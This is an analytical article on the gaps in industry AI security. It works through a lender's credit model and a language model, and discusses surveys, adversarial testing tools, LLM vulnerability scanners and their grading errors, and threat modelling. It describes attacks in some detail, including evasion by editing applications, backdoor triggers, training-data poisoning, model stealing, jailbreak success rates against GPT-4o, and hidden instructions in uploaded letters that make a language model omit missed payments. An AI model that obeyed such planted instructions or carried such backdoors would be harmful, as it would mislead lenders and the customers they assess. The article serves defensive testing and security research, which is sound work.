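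Some of this confidence is justified, since safe mode stops one common attack and a scanned file is likely to be safer than an unscanned one. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and they measured comfort, which may not translate into behaviour. A person who feels comfortable with safe mode might still open the file on an isolated computer. The difference between the two frameworks could come from the names of the settings, as the researchers suggest, or from the extra code that PyTorch users had to fetch.

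Better scanning for malicious code would still leave the lender exposed, because a backdoor can sit entirely in a model's parameters and contain no program code. A "Safe" label on a downloaded language model is therefore no evidence that the model will still mention missed payments when a letter contains a certain phrase. The lender could ask its supplier who tests for such backdoors, and whether the contract covers the damage if nobody does.

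### Larger surveys, vaguer questions

The 2025 and 2026 surveys have far more respondents than the interview studies, but they mostly ask about "AI" in general, which covers at least three jobs. Governing the use of AI includes deciding whether the lender's staff may paste customers' letters into a public chatbot. Securing AI tools includes controlling who can access the rented language model and what data it can reach. Defending a model the company built includes checking the brokers' records. The lender could have a strict chatbot policy and a well-protected language model while nobody defended the credit model.

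ISACA (2026), an association that certifies IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in auditing, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. In its preview of the results, ISACA paraphrases the question as being about who is ultimately responsible for AI, in connection with accountability for harm. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer (CISO). Another 20% did not know.

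The variety of answers is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems, because the respondents work for many different companies and each may have described their own correctly. The 20% who did not know are more worrying, though some of them may work far from where such decisions are made. Respondents who answered "the board" named who has to explain the damage afterwards. But boards don't inspect training records, so they need to assign that task to someone else beforehand.

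*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a smaller survey, in which IANS, a research and advisory firm for security managers, and the recruiting firm Artico Search questioned 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 74% said their company had clearly defined who owned AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The gap was similar for control of the AI security budget, at 81% compared with 50%.

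These figures show that controlling the budget does not guarantee clear ownership of AI governance. If half of the pessimists controlled the budget and 60% of all pessimists did not report clear ownership, then at least one pessimist in ten had the budget without clear ownership. The article does not give the size of the two groups, so we can't calculate an overall percentage. The survey also can't show that clear ownership makes CISOs confident, since optimistic CISOs may be quicker to call the arrangements clear. Artico Search's Steve Martano contrasted the survey with data from vendors, but his own firm recruits security executives and IANS advises them, so neither has reason to play down the finding that CISOs feel better with more staff and their own budget.

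The most encouraging figure on securing AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that promotes good practice in cloud and AI security. Its announcement, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), reports that security teams take the lead in protecting AI at 53% of organisations, but does not reproduce the survey question. The association surveyed 300 IT and security professionals online in the summer of 2025 for *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025). Google commissioned and paid for the work and helped write the questionnaire, while the association analysed the answers. Even with a random sample of 300, the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to 59%, so the figure does not quite support the phrase "the majority".

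More importantly, the respondents seem to have had AI tools in mind. The models they used most were GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, all from outside suppliers. When asked about their main security concern, 52% named data exposure, 12% model tampering and 10% data poisoning. A security team that leads on AI protection at such a company is probably trying to stop confidential documents from leaking through a chatbot. That is a sensible priority, but these answers don't show who would notice 300 false loan records.

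The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to companies separates these matters better than the headline figure does. It recommends identifying which teams own the development, deployment and protection of AI, and who makes decisions about risk. The lender would have to write down four answers, and it might find that its security team is assigned to protect the credit model but has no say in how the data scientists train it.

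The most dramatic figure comes from HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security products, which reports that 73% of organisations have internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. Its March 2026 announcement gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders but does not include the wording of the question. The web page for the report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), advertises research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger number may include people who contributed in some other way, but neither page explains the difference.

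"Conflict over ownership" is also ambiguous. It could mean that no team wants the job, as with the engineer who said it was not his or her problem. It could equally mean that several teams want it, perhaps because AI security now comes with a budget. A chief executive can settle a dispute between teams that want the job by choosing a department, but may never hear about a job that everyone thinks is someone else's.

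The previous edition had a similar result. HiddenLayer (2024) reported that 76% of 250 IT leaders had seen "ongoing internal debate" about which teams should control AI security. The announcement is dated March 2024, but it must be from 2025 because it covers breaches during the whole of 2024. The drop from 76% to 73% doesn't show whether ownership has become clearer. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in samples of this size, and the earlier edition asked about debate, which is milder than the conflict described in the later one.

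## Why are models released without adversarial testing?

Suppose the lender has put one of its data scientists in charge of the credit model's security. She needs to know how easily a broker can fool the model. She can find out before a broker tries by using adversarial testing, which means attacking her own model and measuring how often the attack succeeds. Testing a model as simple as the lender's takes a few hours of work and almost no computing. Yet hardly any of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had done it. Free tools for testing credit models already existed, so the main problem there seems to be that the people who need the tools haven't heard of them. Several well-known testing tools now exist for language models, but their results are hard to trust.

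### Attacking the loan model

The data scientist first writes down what the attacker can change. A broker can't alter the applicant's income, which the lender checks against bank statements, or existing debts, which come from a credit bureau. But he can choose any of eight loan purposes, make the term a year longer or shorter, and misstate monthly living costs by up to 10%. If living costs vary in steps of 1%, each application has 8 × 3 × 21 = 504 versions, including the original.

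The permitted changes must not alter the right answer. If she let the broker reduce the loan amount, some applicants would become more likely to repay, and she would count good advice as an attack. Even letting the broker lengthen the loan is debatable, since smaller monthly payments are easier to keep up.

Next she takes 1,000 past loans that the model would now reject and searches the versions of each for one that scores above 0.7. Trying 20 random versions of each application gets 170 approved. Changing one field at a time, but trying every value, gets 240 approved, and trying all 504 versions gets 380. The attack success rate, which *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes as the standard measure, is therefore 38%, even though the same model is right in about 96% of ordinary cases.

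If she had stopped after the first search, she would have reported 17% and had no reason to doubt it. Here she can stop at 380 because she has tried everything her rules allow. That took 504,000 runs of the model, which a laptop finishes in seconds. A photograph or a letter has far too many possible versions to try them all, so the tester can only keep strengthening the search, for example by using the model's internals to calculate which small change helps the attacker most. The rate she finds is then a minimum, since somebody else may find an attack she missed.

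The 38% also depends on her rules. If she let brokers misstate living costs by 20%, the rate could rise but not fall, even though the model would be no worse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that testers should state the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and what counts as success before comparing any two rates.

### What accuracy leaves out

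The figure of 96% comes from the 40,000 loans that the data scientist set aside for testing. Say the results looked like this:

| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 35,100 | 900 |
| Borrower defaulted | 700 | 3,300 |

The model is right about 38,400 loans, or 96%. Because defaults are rare, data scientists usually look at other measures too. F1 combines the share of rejected borrowers who defaulted (79%) with the share of defaulters the model rejected (82.5%), and here it is 0.80. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, and a model like this one might reach 0.97.

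These are good results, but she calculated all of them from the 40,000 records exactly as they stand. Write $f(x)$ for the model's decision on a record $x$, $y$ for the correct decision, and $\Delta$ for the permitted changes. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{attack success}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x_j+\delta)=\text{approve}]$$

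The accuracy, F1 and AUC calculations include no edited records. Two models could give identical scores to all 40,000 records, and so match on all three metrics, while a broker who edits records could fool one model 380 times in 1,000 and the other five times in 1,000.

Two models with similar accuracy can easily differ in how hard they are to fool. Suppose that in a lender's records, people with secure incomes mostly borrow for home improvement and people in difficulty mostly borrow to consolidate debts. A model can then predict repayment about equally well from income or from the loan's purpose. Only the model that relies on purpose is easy to fool, because a broker can simply state a different purpose on the application.

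Accuracy can be misleading even if the data scientist measures it on the attacked applications. If brokers edit all 4,200 rejected applications in the test set, and 38% of the good borrowers and 38% of the bad ones get through, the model approves another 1,254 people who will default. It also approves 342 good borrowers it had wrongly rejected, which partly offsets the loss in accuracy. Accuracy drops only from 96% to 93.7%, while approved loans that go bad rise from 700 to 1,954.

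### How much a clean result proves

Say she retrains the model, makes one random edit to each of 1,000 new applications that it rejects, and none gets through. Let $p$ be the chance that a random edit succeeds. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence she can rule out any $p$ that would make this result less likely than 5%. The limit is

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

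With 1,000 trials, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.3%. That would be a reassuring limit for a single attempt, but the broker's chance of succeeding at least once in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, where $p$ is the failure rate per attempt. If $p$ is 0.3%, he has a 95% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate a similar case from published research on language models, in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% after 392 attempts.

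The formula also assumes that the attacker chooses edits at random, as the tester did. Suppose the model has a backdoor that is triggered only if the rent ends in 13 cents and the living costs end in 77. One in 10,000 random applications meets both conditions, so a test with 1,000 applications misses the backdoor about nine times out of ten. The bound of 0.3% is still correct for random applications, where the true rate is 0.01%, but the broker who planted the backdoor knows both conditions and succeeds on the first attempt.

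No similar formula covers an attacker who studies the model and adapts, and many published defences have failed against such attackers. A report of "no successful attacks" is therefore of little use unless it also describes how hard the testers searched. Results also go out of date quickly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* recommends repeating the test in cycles, especially after a structural change to the system. The lender retrains its model every month, so it would have to repeat the test every month too.

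### What the builders do instead

Only one of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested a model for its vulnerability to attack. Nearly all of them measured their models' performance, typically with metrics such as F1 and AUC. Mink and colleagues point out that a good score on these metrics has no bearing on whether someone can attack the model.

Several participants also tested their models by hand. A data scientist who worked on financial forecasts and faulty car parts asked colleagues to try any input they liked and promised a treat to anyone who could break the model. Others gave the model to clients and waited for complaints, or tried unusual formats, negative or very large numbers, and complicated sentences.

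Offering colleagues a treat is close to an adversarial test, since it gives them a reason to make the model fail. But nobody had defined which inputs counted, searched them systematically or recorded how often the model failed. Colleagues who type in strange things will probably discover that the model accepts a negative income. They are much less likely to notice that it approves 380 bad applications after a change of purpose or term, because each one looks normal. Mink and colleagues think some of these practitioners may care about security but lack the methods to test for it.

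Many participants would have looked for a ready-made tool, but none of them knew of any, although several were free. Research papers didn't help much. An engineer who built a transcription service said that reproducing a paper's results was "never straightforward", and the participant from military intelligence guessed that only one practitioner in ten could read academic papers. The three participants who had come across the subject at university could each name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

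A speech recognition researcher thought that awareness of adversarial testing would spread if a popular framework such as TensorFlow mentioned it. TensorFlow's security guidance already did so in 2020, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had noted, and linked to CleverHans, a library for testing models against attacks. But people who regard security as another department's job have little reason to read it. Mink and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people mostly adopt a security tool because a colleague or their organisation recommends it. None of the participants in their own study had heard of a testing tool that way. Mink and colleagues suggest that companies make adversarial tests compulsory or let the security team recommend the tools.

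In the 2020 interviews, 22 of 25 organisations said they lacked the right tools. But someone who has never heard of a tool will also say that their organisation doesn't have it, so the interviews don't show whether the tools didn't exist or the interviewees didn't know about them.

### Tools for models like the lender's

Siva Kumar and colleagues listed three code libraries for adversarial testing in 2020: CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). The tester supplies the model and some inputs, and the library searches for changes to the inputs that alter the model's output, with or without knowledge of the model's internals.

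IBM's ART library was the closest match for the lender. Much of the early research was about image recognition, but IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that version 1.0 extended the library to conventional models and tabular data. IBM had business users in mind, since they often keep their data in tables. The extension covers models such as a logistic regression trained on loan records.

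ART now provides many of the tests that the 2020 paper reported missing for attacks such as model stealing. Cankurt (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences, covering evasion, poisoning, model stealing and inference about the training data. The library works with all the major frameworks and has moved from a single company to the Linux Foundation's AI and data branch.

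The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox doesn't seem to be developing quickly, however. In June 2026, its latest version was almost a year old, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The page listed about 27,700 downloads in 30 days, but that includes downloads by automated systems, so fewer people must use the library.

ART also has a security problem. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 in all versions up to 1.20.1, which was still the latest in June. One component loads model files without PyTorch's "weights_only" setting, which protects users from code hidden in a downloaded model. Someone who uses that component to test how well a suspicious model resists attacks could infect their computer by opening the file. The flaw doesn't make the rest of ART useless, but a security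 team that looks up the library will see the severity score first.

In ordinary software development, an automated pipeline runs security checks whenever a programmer submits new code. Siva Kumar and colleagues hoped that tests for attacks on models would become part of this pipeline, so that engineers wouldn't have to learn another process. The lender could easily run its search through 504 versions of each application after every monthly retraining, which would add less than a minute.

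But the data scientist can't use a library to find out that brokers can invent a loan purpose but not an income, or to decide whether a success rate of 5% should stop a release. They would have to ask the loan officers about the first and the product manager about the second, which may well take longer than programming the test.

### Scanners for language models

The lender's rented language model needs a different kind of test, because an attacker can write anything in a letter. The best-known open-source tools for this include garak, which has ties to Nvidia, and PyRIT from Microsoft. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared these two with Giskard, from a company of the same name, and Meta's CyberSecEval.

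All four scanners work in much the same way. An attacker component sends the model texts meant to provoke a forbidden answer, and a grader component uses each answer to determine whether the attack succeeded. The attacker can use a fixed collection of texts or have another language model write new ones. The grader can search the answers for certain words or use a language model to judge them. The tester then gets the success rates, usually in a report.

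Of the tools, Garak had the largest collection, with nearly 4,000 mostly fixed texts. PyRIT uses language models to write most of its texts and can hold a conversation over several turns, adjusting its approach after each answer. Giskard adapts its attacks to a description of the application. CyberSecEval focuses on models that write code.

PyRIT is under active development. *PyRIT* (2024), a paper by Microsoft's AI red team, reports that the team had used the tool in more than 100 operations. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers describe moving from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation. They value being able to test at scale because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and only many repetitions show how likely a failure is. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0 to July 2026 and version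 1.1.0 to September, and reports about 80,000 downloads in the 30 days to the end of September. This is almost three times ART's figure from June, although the two counts come from different sources. Version 1.0.0 also adopted some attack techniques from garak.

Companies can also automate these tests. According to Microsoft's *Releases* page, a rewrite in PyRIT version 0.10.0 laid the foundation for automated testing with a command-line scanner, which a build pipeline can run unattended. Microsoft has also built PyRIT into an "AI Red Teaming Agent" on its cloud platform, available as a public preview.

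The scanners are weakest at grading the answers. Brokman and colleagues ran the four scanners on four language models and then judged more than 1,000 of the answers themselves. All the scanners made mistakes, and in the worst case one of garak's graders misjudged 37% of successful attacks. Graders that used a language model, as in PyRIT and Giskard, did better than those that searched for words.

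One grader counted the word "unethical" as a refusal, when the model had just said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another looked for a name followed by a colon, but the model had left out the colon. A third, itself a language model, identified the forbidden information in an answer as harmful but passed the answer because it also contained a polite refusal. In four of the five mistakes that the researchers print, the grader missed a successful attack, which would have led a company to think its model was safer than it was.

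The success rates also varied widely between scanners. For attempts to talk GPT-4o out of its restrictions, garak reported 55%, CyberSecEval 49%, PyRIT 9% and Giskard 8%. Some of the difference comes from grading errors, but the tools also use different attacks. A company that ran only Giskard might have released a model it would have held back after running garak. These results date from the second half of 2024, and at least PyRIT has changed a lot since then, so the error rates no longer describe the current versions.

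The effect of a bad grader is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of successful attacks that the grader recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the scanner will on average report

$$r = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured success rate is 60% for the first ($t$ = 0.9, $f$ = 0.3) and 46% for the second ($t$ = 0.76, $f$ = 0.16). A buyer comparing these rates would choose the second model, although both are equally easy to attack.

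False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that hidden instructions in letters work against the lender's language model 2% of the time, and that the grader correctly flags 90% of the successes but also flags 10% of the failures. The scanner will show an attack success rate of 11.6%, and more than four out of five of its alarms will be false. If the lender's pipeline stops every release above 5%, it will stop nearly all of them, and sooner or later somebody under pressure to launch will switch the check off.

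Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft found two further problems in published tests. One is that the results depend on how many times each request is sent. Chu and colleagues had sent 160 supposedly harmful requests once each to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 and reported that it complied with 31%. The Microsoft team sent each request 50 times, with the model set to answer more randomly, and it complied with 83% at least once. They used a slightly different grader, but that can hardly explain most of the gap.

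The other problem is that some of the requests did not clearly break the rules, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence about safety. One of the 160 asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a supplier's rules would forbid. The researchers considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

Ready-made requests are a poor fit for the lender in any case. They are designed to provoke insults or malware, while the lender wants to know whether a letter can make the model leave out two missed payments. The data scientist would have to write several hundred test letters herself. Grading them would be easier, because she knows which payments were missed and only has to check whether the summary mentions them. PyRIT allows this kind of customisation, but Brokman and colleagues warn that it takes considerable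 skill in writing instructions for language models. They recommend garak to large organisations with many different uses and Giskard to those that want tests for one product without much manual work.

### What security chiefs name as obstacles

The most recent figures on what keeps companies from securing AI come from Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026*. Pentera, which sells automated security testing, commissioned the survey from the research firm Global Surveyz. In December 2025, 300 security chiefs and other senior executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees answered a roughly eight-minute online questionnaire. One question asked for their two biggest barriers.

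| Barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise in the company | 50% |
| Not knowing where the company uses AI | 48% |
| Lack of dedicated security tools | 36% |
| Unclear testing methods | 30% |
| Limited budget | 17% |

Pentera's survey question doesn't quite support its conclusion that the difficulties are "foundational, not budget-driven". Respondents could name only two barriers, so the 83% who left out the budget may still have too little money but consider two other barriers worse. Expertise also costs money, and a security chief who can't afford a specialist could reasonably choose either budget or expertise as the barrier.

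The 36% who lack dedicated tools probably know that such tools exist. In another question, 64% of respondents said they were evaluating security tools for AI, while only 11% already had any. Most of these companies seem not to have chosen or bought a tool yet. In the 2023 interviews, by contrast, the people building the models didn't know such tools existed, which is a less convenient finding for a company that sells security tests.

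Pentera reports that 52% of companies include AI systems among the targets of their penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. When asked which AI-related scenarios they test, only 4% said they had not added any. Both answers can be true because the list of scenarios includes phishing messages written by AI, which test a company's staff rather than its models. The list also includes prompt injection, which does test a model, but it omits poisoning, model stealing, and evasion attacks on a model that the company has trained itself. The lender could select several scenarios without ever having tried to fool its credit model.

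Insurers may push more companies into testing. In the same survey, 44% of respondents said their cyber insurer required proof of penetration testing for AI systems. However, insurers might accept a test of just the servers on which the model runs. Nearly a third of security chiefs named unclear testing methods as one of their two biggest barriers, which suggests that many would find it hard to say what a proper test should include.

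## Why are threat models vague or mistaken?

The lender's data scientist could test the credit model only because she had first written down what a broker can change on an application. If she had asked her colleagues what they feared, one might have said that "someone could hack the model", which is true of any model and so would have given her nothing to test.

She can do more with a statement like this: "A broker with one paid account can submit 100 applications a day. He sees the scores but not the model's parameters, and he wants the model to approve one particular customer it has rejected." She can act as this broker and count how often she succeeds.

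### What each detail decides

"Someone" might be a stranger on the internet, whom the lender can keep out with passwords, or the broker, who has a password but has also signed a contract. If the broker falsifies an application, the lender can close his account and demand his commission back. Those penalties wouldn't deter a stranger. The lender can't choose between a better login page and a stricter contract until it knows which of them it is defending against.

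The word "hack" doesn't specify the attacker's goal. In the data scientist's earlier test, 380 of 1,000 rejected applications had at least one version that the model approved, so a broker who tries every version has about a 38% chance with any one rejected customer. If he has ten such customers and needs only one approval, his chance is $1-0.62^{10}$, or about 99%, assuming the ten cases are independent. A rival lender who wants to copy the model doesn't need any approvals. To test for copying, the data scientist would have to build a copy and check how closely its scores match the original's.

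Whether a query limit helps depends on how many queries the attack needs. A broker who changes one field at a time has 29 new versions to try: seven other purposes, two other terms and 20 other amounts for living costs. In the test, this worked for 240 of the 1,000 applications. A limit of 100 submissions a day lets him try all 29 in one day, and all 503 new combinations of the three fields in six. A lower daily limit would also restrict honest brokers. Because this broker wants one particular customer approved, it makes more sense to limit the number of versions per customer, for example by sending the fourth version to a loan officer. Opening five accounts would then no longer help him, as long as the lender recognises the customer.

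The claim that the broker doesn't see the model's parameters also needs checking. If the model is a logistic regression that returns precise scores, a busy broker can calculate the parameters from 21 applications, which he can collect from his ordinary customers on the first day. He can then submit only the best version of each customer's application, so the limit per customer doesn't stop him either. The lender would have to hide the scores, and the data scientist would then have to test how well the broker can rebuild the model from decisions alone.

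The statement doesn't cover the training data, which this broker can also influence because he reports how his customers' loans turned out. Searching through versions of an application won't reveal whether he has poisoned that data. The lender therefore needs another threat model, in which the broker can falsify the outcomes of his own customers' loans before each monthly retraining, can't see anybody else's records, and wants customers like his to score higher next year.

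### What practitioners picture

People who learned about security from ordinary software tend to fill such gaps by imagining an intruder breaking in. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners imagine attacks in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, the published version of *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. The researchers interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, after two multinationals assessed the risks of taking part and declined.

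The participants knew machine learning well. Of the 14 who answered a questionnaire about their background, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on the subject and nine had a doctorate. Six had a similar background in security.

The interviews lasted about 40 minutes. Participants described one of their projects, drew its steps on a digital whiteboard and talked about possible threats. The interviewers waited until the end to present specific attacks on models and ask what these would mean for the project. This order let them distinguish what participants already worried about from what they could discuss once prompted. A third of the participants had not mentioned attacks on models until the interviewers asked. Two researchers coded the interviews and drawings independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the drawings.

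When discussing attacks on models, participants often ended up describing break-ins. One said that an attacker attempting evasion would need to know "which keys we use", meaning access keys or tokens. Another thought membership inference was possible only if somebody logged in to the company's computers. A third expected that an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison data, although poisoned data can arrive as an ordinary user upload.

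The word "backdoor" also caused confusion. The researchers meant a hidden trigger in a model, but one participant thought of malicious Python modules, because in ordinary security a backdoor is a secret way into a computer. The participant had named a real risk, though a different one from the risk in the question, because someone who controls a library that the company uses for training could tamper with the resulting model.

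Bieringer and colleagues also checked whether participants had simply misnamed threats they understood, and don't think they had. Eleven participants talked about data breaches and only three about membership inference, although both can expose the people in the training data. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned conventional defences such as passwords or encryption, and the other two mentioned no defences. Eight mentioned something that makes attacks on models harder, but they had often introduced it for another reason. Three, for example, had people involved in the model's work, but not with attackers in mind. A company that doesn't know this is a defence may drop it to save money.

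Security training did not reliably make participants more precise. One participant, who had 15 years of experience, worked in cybersecurity and had completed lectures in both security and machine learning, was asked to specify a threat model and said, "It's like everywhere. Internal threats, external threats." A computer vision practitioner who reported no security training was much more precise, saying that somebody could send the company 100,000 images, collect the results and try to build a model from them. That answer includes a goal, a method and a number of queries, so a data scientist could quickly turn it into a test. A sample of 15 participants is too small to establish how much training helps in general, but these answers suggest that someone can know a lot about security without being able to describe a specific attacker.

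Mink and colleagues found mistakes with more direct consequences. One engineer worked at a data science contractor that let customers query its models over the internet. The engineer was worried about adversarial examples, but believed an attacker could use them only after getting deep into the company's backend servers, and so did not consider them very problematic. Mink and colleagues point out that a black-box attacker can construct adversarial examples by sending queries through the public interface. Because of this mistake about access, the company would probably have spent its money on guarding the servers.

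The banking manager who relied on the security team as the first line of defence also had a threat model that left out the people with the easiest access. Clients of the bank could submit data to its models and see the results. The manager worried mainly about thieves breaking in to copy the bank's financial data, and the security team could protect against that. But a dishonest client could use the models' answers to learn about the training data without breaking in. Mink and colleagues did not attack either system, so it remains unclear how much damage a client could have done.

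A short explanation of the subject doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. Towards the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition and several examples. Some participants then formed the same misconceptions, which took a detailed discussion to clear up. A few had also confused adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, a method of training two models against each other that is unrelated to attackers. An hour of compulsory training might therefore make a company's staff more confident without making them better informed.

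### One model or the whole workflow

Practitioners do have one advantage over most researchers, who usually study a single model in isolation. Eleven of the 15 participants in Bieringer and colleagues' study explained their projects as a sequence of steps, six described several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and five included the larger product around the model.

A researcher who tested only the lender's credit model would miss attacks on the language model used alongside it. An applicant can change the purpose of the loan to raise the score, and upload a letter with a hidden instruction that makes the language model omit two missed payments from its summary. The loan officer then sees a good score and a good summary, which seem to confirm each other. Someone who has drawn the whole workflow is more likely to notice this.

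The disadvantage is that it's hard to be exact about a system with ten parts. Bieringer and colleagues found that a high-level view seemed to make it harder for at least some participants to assess threats. One first said the countermeasures were "all in the API", the interface through which other programs use the model, and could give details only after looking at the documentation. The lender could avoid this by drawing the whole workflow once and then writing a separate threat model for each point where outside data comes in: the brokers' loan records, the application form and the uploaded letters.

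### What researchers assume

A company that consults research for its threat model will often find attackers unlike those it faces. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues compared the access that academic papers assume attackers have with the access that companies actually give. Between April and July 2023, they used social media, personal contacts and online communities to recruit 271 people who worked with AI. Each person answered up to 43 questions, and those about access and data concerned a single project. About half had models in production.

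The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but kept the training data and parameters private. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, 7.4% accepted queries but did not show the outputs, and 1.8% made everything accessible.

White-box evasion was possible for 4.1% of respondents' models, and black-box evasion for 34.6%. A company whose data scientist has only read about white-box attacks may conclude that it is safe because outsiders can't see the model, much as the contractor's engineer did.

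The number of queries in research papers also differs from what companies allow. Grosse and colleagues took the papers' figures from existing reviews and compared them with the total number of queries an outsider could send while a model was available.

| Total queries | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model stealing papers that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|---|
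| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

Most attacks in evasion papers thus need a number of queries that very few companies set as their limit. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a model with no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Such an attack could reach about 24% of respondents' models, the sum of the last three rows. By the same reasoning, Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing fewer than 100 queries could reach between 28.8% and 44.4%. Attacks that need fewer queries would therefore expose more companies, but existing attacks already apply to many.

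The lender limits each broker to 100 queries a day, so if each version of the model is in use for a month, one broker can send it about 3,000 queries. That is enough for nearly all the evasion attacks in the table. A product manager who compared the daily limit with the figures in a paper could easily put the lender in the row for fewer than 100 queries by mistake.

The papers on poisoning assume that the attacker has a lot of control over the data. Of 16 papers in an earlier review, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three had the attacker alter more. A broker would have to falsify 20,000 of the lender's 200,000 loan records to reach 10%. The 300 records he planted for his backdoor are 0.15%. The lender might read that most attacks need at least 10% and stop worrying about brokers, even though a few researchers have shown that attacks can work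 with less than 3%.

Grosse and colleagues asked what share of the training data came from public sources such as the internet, where strangers could have altered it. For 30.3% of respondents the answer was none, and for another 20.4% it was less than a tenth. The researchers estimate that fewer than 10.7% were in the range of 10% to 30% that most papers study, but the true figure is uncertain. The range may well be rare, but the questionnaire would have made it look rare in any case, because it offered "10%–15%" and "25%–50%" but nothing in between. Someone who took a fifth of the data from the internet had no correct option to choose.

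The share of public data is also only a rough measure of how much data an attacker can change. The figures may overstate the danger because few attackers could alter everything a company collects from the internet, but they may understate it for companies like the lender, whose brokers supply records privately.

Attackers could also reach companies that keep their own data closed through the outside models those companies use. Only about a quarter of the survey's respondents used no outside models, and 48.1% took a model that somebody else had trained and trained it further on their own data. Anyone who plants a backdoor in such a model before the company downloads it needs no access to the company's data. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers in the review covered this case.

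### How far to trust the survey

All these percentages are shares of the full 271 respondents, including those who skipped the question. 25.1% left at least one of the four questions about access blank, coincidentally the same share as gave no access. 20.7% skipped the question about public training data, and 19.1% skipped the one about the number of queries. Among the 203 people who answered all four access questions, about 44% let outsiders send queries and see outputs, and about 33% gave no access. If people skipped questions because their systems were sensitive, both sets of figures are somewhat inaccurate.

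A more important limit is that the results cover only outsiders. Grosse and colleagues counted clients as part of a company's internal access, and the lender's brokers are clients. The lender's data scientist would probably have ticked "under access control" for the scoring service, so the lender would not have counted as open to outsiders, even though brokers query its model every day. The 25.1% with "no access" may therefore include companies whose most likely attacker has an account. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater than they measured.

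They also tested what might explain why some companies give more access than others. Knowledge of security, or of AI security in particular, was not significantly related to who could see the data, query the model or view its outputs. Because they tested 56 combinations, they set a very strict significance threshold, so they could have missed weaker relationships. Still, the result fits the explanation that companies open a model to customers to sell something, and whoever makes that decision isn't thinking about attackers.

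Researchers have good reason to study powerful attackers, because a defence that holds against someone who knows every parameter should also hold against someone who knows less. Grosse and colleagues don't dismiss the academic threat models, since they found some companies that gave the necessary access for each of the six attacks they studied. But the attackers that researchers choose in order to make defences as strong as possible are a poor guide to the ones companies will face. For example, more than half of the respondents worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, such as the twenty facts on a loan application, and about 38% relied on subject experts. An attacker may need the same expertise to know which changes will look plausible.

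### What attack catalogues supply

Companies can look up known attacks in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rather than think of every attack themselves. The catalogue grew out of a repository that Microsoft and MITRE released in 2020. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release had 16 tactics, which are the stages or aims of an attack, and about 170 techniques and sub-techniques for carrying them out. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, also counts 57 case studies and 35 countermeasures.

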